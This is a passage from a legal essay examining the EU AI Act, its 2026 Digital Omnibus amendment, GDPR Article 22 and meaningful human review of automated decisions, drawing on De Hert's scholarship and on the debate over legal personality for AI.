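The adopted Act bans practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Its requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, good data, technical documentation and human oversight. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, credit and policing, and those that are part of products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices. Lighter duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with AI. A separate chapter, absent from the Commission's draft, covers general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

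The definitions in the final text depart from the authors' reading. Legislators replaced the confusing word "user" with "deployer" and recognised "affected persons" as a separate group. The law's stated purpose also fits the authors' explanation poorly. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, the first aim is to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of AI, although the law also aims to protect fundamental rights.

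In substance, however, the Act was closer to the GDPR than the draft had been. Public bodies and some private deployers must assess the effects of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights, an assessment designed to complement the GDPR's impact assessment. The Act also allows anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to a market surveillance authority. People significantly affected by certain decisions may ask the deployer to explain the role a high-risk system played in them, a right that recalls the GDPR's Article 22 on automated decisions. Both rights survived the 2026 amendment, as Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows from the consolidated text.

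The complaint right is weaker than the one in the GDPR. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, as it would a report about a faulty product. Under the GDPR, the authority has to investigate an individual's complaint and report the outcome to that person, who can go to court if it does not. The weaker right comes close to the disappointment that Papakonstantinou and De Hert predicted.

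The AI Act creates a European AI Board, but market surveillance authorities do most of the supervision. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The GDPR has no such central enforcer for private companies.

### Simplification and integration

In *Post-GDPR Lawmaking in the Digital Data Society* (2023), a chapter he wrote alone, De Hert examined a second wave of laws, those of the European Strategy for Data. He asked whether legislators had integrated the GDPR into them, denied it or mimicked it, and his subtitle, "Mimesis without Integration", gives his answer. He argued that new laws should instead connect carefully with the GDPR's existing rules and principles, and that only then could the boundaries of data protection law work properly. The 2021 post had a different emphasis, ending with a call for each new law to "create a story of its own". Integration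 is the better remedy for the company with several legal roles, since a law with an entirely original vocabulary would only give it another role.

The EU has since begun to simplify these laws. In November 2025 the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus. Legislators dealt with the part on AI first, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026. Its official title includes the name "Digital Omnibus on AI" in brackets, so the habit of naming laws extends to amendments.

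*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, summarises the main changes. The rules for high-risk systems used for sensitive purposes will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the amendment will also ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission justified the delays partly by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Papakonstantinou and De Hert had correctly warned in 2022 that certification and similar mechanisms might take years to become effective.

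The amendment does deal with some overlaps. It lets the Commission limit the AI Act where a sector's safety law already has its own rules for AI. Legislators went further for machinery, to which most of the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendment, explains that the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law. This is integration in De Hert's sense, but it is between the AI Act and product-safety law, and does not help companies reconcile the AI Act with the GDPR.

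The rest of the package addresses his complaint more directly. The Commission proposed to merge the Data Governance Act, which Papakonstantinou and De Hert consider a plain imitation of the GDPR, into the Data Act, which regulates access to data from connected products. It also proposed to let companies report security incidents under several laws through one portal, which would reduce the duplicate duties the two scholars had worried about. But in the summer of 2026, Parliament and Council were still negotiating the changes to the GDPR, the Data Act and the cybersecurity rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

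A new provision, Article 4a, does link the AI Act to data protection law. It allows the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to correct bias in AI systems if this is strictly necessary and anonymous or artificial data would not be enough. A company that tests a recruitment tool for bias against an ethnic minority can now rely on the AI Act for permission to use such data. It is still a provider under that Act and a controller under the GDPR, so it may have to justify the same test to two authorities.

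## Human control of automated decisions and legal personality for AI

Gutwirth and De Hert classed data protection law's limits on automated decisions as opacity tools. These limits go back to Article 15 of the 1995 Directive, which authorities rarely enforced and controllers easily avoided. De Hert has studied its successor, Article 22 of the GDPR, with Guillermo Lazcoz, who was a doctoral candidate at the University of the Basque Country when they began publishing on it.

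### Article 22 and a refused loan

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. Losing a welfare benefit is a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

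A controller may still leave such a decision to software in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

For decisions based on contract or consent, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR does not specify what safeguards an authorising law must contain. Under all three exceptions, decisions may use sensitive data only if there are safeguards and either explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law.

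If a woman applies online for a loan and the bank's software rates her a bad risk, an employee has to consider her application before the bank refuses it, unless an exception applies. The employee may use the rating but must be free to grant the loan. Lawyers call this a human in the loop. If she has explicitly consented to an automated decision, the human is out of the loop, meaning that the software may refuse her at once and an employee has to look at the case only if she asks.

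When a bank employee takes part in a decision about a person, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the bank can avoid the duty to explain the logic of its software. The person is then less protected in this respect than under a solely automated decision, although better protected in another. Lazcoz and De Hert think that people should receive this explanation whether or not an employee took part.

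### A second-class right

In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, Lazcoz and De Hert (2022) conclude that Article 22 of the GDPR can be enforced if lawyers read it differently. They feared that it would otherwise become an unenforceable "second-class right", a label scholars had used for the old Article 15, because its exceptions are wide, its key word "solely" is vague and courts had seldom applied it. Scholars had also concentrated on whether people have a right to an explanation and had neglected human intervention. The text appeared first as a Brussels Privacy Hub working paper and in 2023 as an article in *Computer Law & Security Review*.

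Lazcoz and De Hert start their reading with the Commission's drafts of the 1995 Directive. In 1990 the Commission worried that institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" and that people would lose any influence over the outcome. In 1992 it added that sophisticated software looks objective, so an official may give its results too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The first worry is about the person affected, who needs a way to contest the decision. Lazcoz and De Hert think lawyers usually forget the second worry, that the controller may lose control of its own decisions.

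An individual right is poorly suited to the second worry, because the loan applicant has to know that she can object and have the time and confidence to do so. The computer scientist Reuben Binns, whom the authors cite, adds that only people who were wrongly refused will complain. Nobody contests a loan that the software should not have granted, so the bank never hears about those mistakes.

Lazcoz and De Hert therefore treat human intervention mainly as part of accountability. The bank must ensure that its decisions are lawful, fair and accurate, whether or not anyone complains, and must be able to prove it. Human review is one way to meet this obligation. The applicant keeps her right to a review, but the bank must also show that its reviewers are effective.

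The case of Foodinho, an Italian food delivery platform, fits this view. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the company €2.6 million for managing its riders with discriminatory algorithms. Lazcoz and De Hert cite the decision because Foodinho relied on the contract exception without providing the safeguards it requires. The authority also criticised the company for failing to check that its automated decisions and data were correct, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, a 2022 analysis of European cases. Article 22 does not expressly require such checks, so the authority was already treating them as part of the controller's general responsibility.

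Lazcoz and De Hert also discuss SyRI, a Dutch government system that produced risk reports on individuals to detect fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague declined to decide whether these reports were automated decisions under the GDPR, because it could review the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights without settling that question. It found that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life and that the legislation violated Article 8. Lazcoz and De Hert conclude that whether a decision interferes with privacy depends on its effect, not on whether a human is involved, so a government cannot fix an intrusive system just by having an official read its reports.

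### What makes human intervention meaningful

A bank could avoid the ban in Article 22 if having a clerk press "confirm" counted as human intervention. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities required human intervention to be meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. When an applicant requests a review, this includes anything the applicant adds. The Amsterdam District Court adopted this standard in cases about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

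The guidelines are easier to apply to a clerk without authority than to an employee who is free to disagree with the software but never does. Lazcoz and De Hert argue that nobody can detect such deference in a single case, because a reviewer who agrees with the software may have thought carefully or not at all. They would therefore look at how the whole system performs over time, and they reject the scholar Guido Noto La Diega's view that one must judge case by case whether an intervention is meaningful.

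They propose using the data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires one for any systematic and extensive evaluation of people that is based on automated processing and leads to decisions with serious effects. The word "solely" does not appear in this provision, so a bank cannot avoid the duty by adding an employee to the process. In the assessment, the bank would record at what stage the employee takes part, how much discretion the employee has and how the human and automated parts of the process affect the results. It would also examine incentives, because an employee who has to explain every departure from the rating, but never has to explain agreement, will probably agree.

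The authors admit that an impact assessment is largely a self-assessment. The controller must consult the people affected only "where appropriate" and review the assessment only "where necessary". A bank that has saved money by automating decisions is unlikely to look hard for evidence that its reviewers are ineffective. The proposal therefore depends on data protection authorities that ask to see these assessments and know how to evaluate them.

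If an assessment shows that human review achieves nothing, Lazcoz and De Hert want the controller first to reorganise the work. Following Binns, they suggest that software could find patterns across many cases while people attend to individual circumstances. The loan officer, for example, might stop checking the software's arithmetic and instead ask whether last year's missed payments were due to an illness. If no arrangement works, the decision legally counts as solely automated, and the controller must find an exception or stop. This is the strictest part of their argument, because a failed safeguard then becomes a breach of the ban on solely automated decisions.

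### The AI Act and the proposal to rewrite Article 22

The GDPR regulates the bank that uses the software but imposes few duties on the company that designed it. Article 14 of the AI Act fills this gap for high-risk systems such as credit-scoring software. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its results, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These duties apply even if a human makes the final decision.

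Lazcoz and De Hert, writing about the 2021 draft, welcomed this as a sign that the Commission no longer considered a human reviewer alone sufficient. They also approved of the draft's link to the GDPR, under which the bank would use the provider's information in its own impact assessment. They found the draft better coordinated with the GDPR on this point than other recent EU laws, which De Hert and Papakonstantinou had accused of copying the GDPR.

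They noted in a footnote that the draft's preamble referred to overseers with competence, training and authority, but no article obliged the organisation using the system to appoint such people. Legislators added this obligation in Article 26 of the final Act. It will apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

Compliance with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR, because a provider can build an override function that employees never use. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that decisions on Portuguese exam monitoring, Dutch gun permits and Austrian jobseekers show that giving a person the power to decide may not be enough. That person also needs instructions or training on when to follow the system and when to depart from it.

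Lazcoz and De Hert also proposed changing the GDPR, first in a blog post, *Radical rewriting of Article 22 GDPR on machine decisions* (2021). In the working paper they suggested replacing "solely" with wording that covers any automated decision "without meaningful human intervention", and giving people a right to meaningful intervention on request. This would mostly write the authorities' guidelines into the law, but it would give courts a firmer basis for rejecting token review, because guidelines do not bind courts.

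### SCHUFA and after

The Court of Justice delivered its first major judgment on Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a person's score, and a bank had relied on it to refuse credit. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision because it played a "determining role" in the bank's choice. Without that ruling, the agency and the bank could each have argued that Article 22 did not apply to them, since the agency had produced the score and the bank had taken the decision.

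Mike (2026) explains in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that the judgment also confirmed that Article 22 is a ban and that people do not have to invoke it. Lazcoz and De Hert had taken the same position against a minority of scholars. They had also doubted whether a 2014 German judgment on SCHUFA still justified the view that minimal human involvement was enough, and the Court's approach bears out that doubt.

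The SCHUFA judgment leaves open how much influence is "determining". Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, considers SCHUFA an easy case because the evidence showed that the bank had no real discretion. Cases are harder when software sorts visa applications or flags suspicious claims and an official may or may not follow it. Palmiotto notes that national courts and authorities decide such cases by looking at reporting lines, chains of approval, staff training and internal policies. This is close to what Lazcoz and De Hert recommended, although the courts and authorities examine the organisation after something has gone wrong.

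In February 2025, the Court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria that the controller must explain the logic of an automated decision concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can contest the result. The controller cannot refuse simply by invoking trade secrets, because a court or authority must weigh those against the person's interest. The loan applicant should therefore learn how the bank used her data, not just which types of data it used. Mike, who also surveys national cases, concludes that human review fails the legal test if reviewers have no criteria for interpreting the software's output or no authority to depart from it.

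While the courts were strengthening Article 22, the Commission proposed to loosen it. Its Digital Omnibus would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change. At present, a bank can rely on the contract exception only if automation is necessary for the loan contract, which is hard to show when its staff could decide. Under the proposal, the exception would apply even where a human could take the same decision, and applicants would more often have to ask for a human after a refusal. De Hert and Lazcoz wanted to rewrite the article in the opposite direction.

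The proposed change to Article 22 may not survive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, appeared to drop it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must now negotiate with Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Until they reach a deal, the present Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment remain the law.

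### Do people simply defer to machines?

Critics of human oversight doubt that better rules can make it work. People under time pressure tend to accept a computer's recommendation, especially if they cannot see how the computer reached it. Their approval may then do harm, because a refusal looks more considered when an employee has signed it, and the employee may take the blame for a fault in the software. Lazcoz and De Hert cite the legal scholar Ida Koivisto, who warns that human mediation can make a system seem more legitimate while revealing less of the truth about it.

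They accept most of this. They call human intervention no panacea and doubt that it can make up for a badly flawed system. They reply that deference is a reason to test oversight, and that some studies have found that well-designed cooperation between people and software reduces discrimination and improves decisions. They present their approach as trial and error, and write that the law should find better remedies if meaningful intervention proves impossible.

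This is a fair reply, but it would be stronger if they had specified a test. If a bank's reviewers overturn none of a thousand refusals, the staff may be passive or the software may be accurate. The bank could find out which by asking other employees to decide a sample of the same applications without seeing the ratings. Without such a comparison, an impact assessment may record that a human was present and competent, but not whether they made any difference.

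*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) builds on their framework and criticises the law for neglecting the reviewers. Anna Levitina, a lawyer and doctoral researcher in Barcelona, points out that reviewers have their own prejudices and may distrust a good system as easily as they trust a bad one. She wants impact assessments to examine reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character. She also proposes regular performance reviews, records of why reviewers overrode the software, and protection for employees who report problems. Without such measures, she argues, the AI Act's requirement for competent overseers could have no practical effect, because deployers do not have to prove that their staff meet it.

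Levitina's proposals on training and records would provide much of the evidence needed for Lazcoz and De Hert's assessments. Moral character is a more doubtful criterion because an employer cannot reliably measure it, and trying to would mean collecting sensitive judgements about employees. She acknowledges that her programme would be costly and that, without a legal duty, many organisations would do only the minimum.

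### Should AI be a legal person?

A legal person is anything the law allows to hold its own rights and duties, such as a company, which can own property and appear in court. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. By October 2020 it had changed its position and refused to give AI systems legal personality in three resolutions, on ethics, civil liability and intellectual property.

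Papakonstantinou and De Hert (2020), in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, a post on the European Law Blog, argued that the European Parliament was wrong to reject legal personality for AI. They started from three conditions that Frits Hondius, a pioneer of European data protection law, set out in 1980 for when a new technology needs entirely new law. The problem must fall outside the existing branches of law, or under several that cannot each solve it alone. It must affect much of society for a long time. The new law must also lead to basic principles that the constitutional system accepts. They thought AI met all three conditions, yet Parliament proposed only to patch existing laws.

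Their main argument concerns liability. An AI product may involve many developers and operators in several countries, linked by complicated contracts. An injured person would need expensive lawyers and technicians to find out which developer or operator was at fault. If the AI system were a legal person, the victim would have one identifiable opponent close to home. They call this advantage proximity, and claim a second, flexibility, because tax, employment and criminal law could each decide how to treat the new "digital person", as they do with companies.

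Papakonstantinou and De Hert reject two of Parliament's reasons for opposing legal personality for AI. Parliament had mentioned legal personality together with human conscience. They reply that companies have no conscience either, and that humans would run AI systems just as they run companies. Parliament also feared that granting intellectual property rights to AI would discourage human creators. They consider this protectionism, which they think never works for long.

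The comparison with companies shows that legal personality for AI is possible, but not that it would leave victims better off. Critics of the 2017 plan warned that it would let manufacturers "off the liability hook", as Gizmodo Australia reported. An AI system owns nothing unless someone gives it money or insurance. If the law treated the system as the wrongdoer and the manufacturer as a separate person, a victim might win in court but collect nothing. Company law has long had this problem with subsidiaries that hold few assets, and it needs special rules to hold their owners liable.

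Papakonstantinou and De Hert conceded that people might use legal personality to deflect liability, perhaps for self-driving cars or military operations, and that the option should perhaps not exist in such cases. But these are among the cases in which AI can do the most damage, so excluding them removes much of the liability argument for legal personality. Papakonstantinou and De Hert do not say who would fund a digital person or when its owners would have to pay. They recommended first testing the idea in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised experiment.

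A legislator can also give victims a single party to sue without creating a new kind of legal person. It can make one of the companies involved liable to the victim and let that company recover the money from the others. The GDPR already does something similar for the loan applicant, who does not have to find out who wrote the software because the bank, as controller, has to answer for the decision.

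For the same reason, the post is hard to reconcile with De Hert's work with Lazcoz. If a bank's AI system became a digital person and the bank remained the controller, the applicant would gain little from the system's new status. If the system became the controller instead, she would have a right to human intervention from a controller that is not human, and the bank could abdicate its responsibility in the way Lazcoz and De Hert want to prevent. In a footnote to their working paper, they also quote the scholars Robbins and Henschke, who hold that only a human being can accept moral responsibility for restricting someone's rights.

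The two texts do not contradict each other outright. They have different co-authors, and one deals with compensation for damage while the other deals with control over decisions. Both aim to spare people from having to search a complicated system for someone to hold responsible. The post also assumes that humans will continue to run AI. Its proposal would be compatible with the later work if it kept the controller's duties and made the owners pay whatever the digital person could not, but it would then lose most of its practical advantage over ordinary liability rules.
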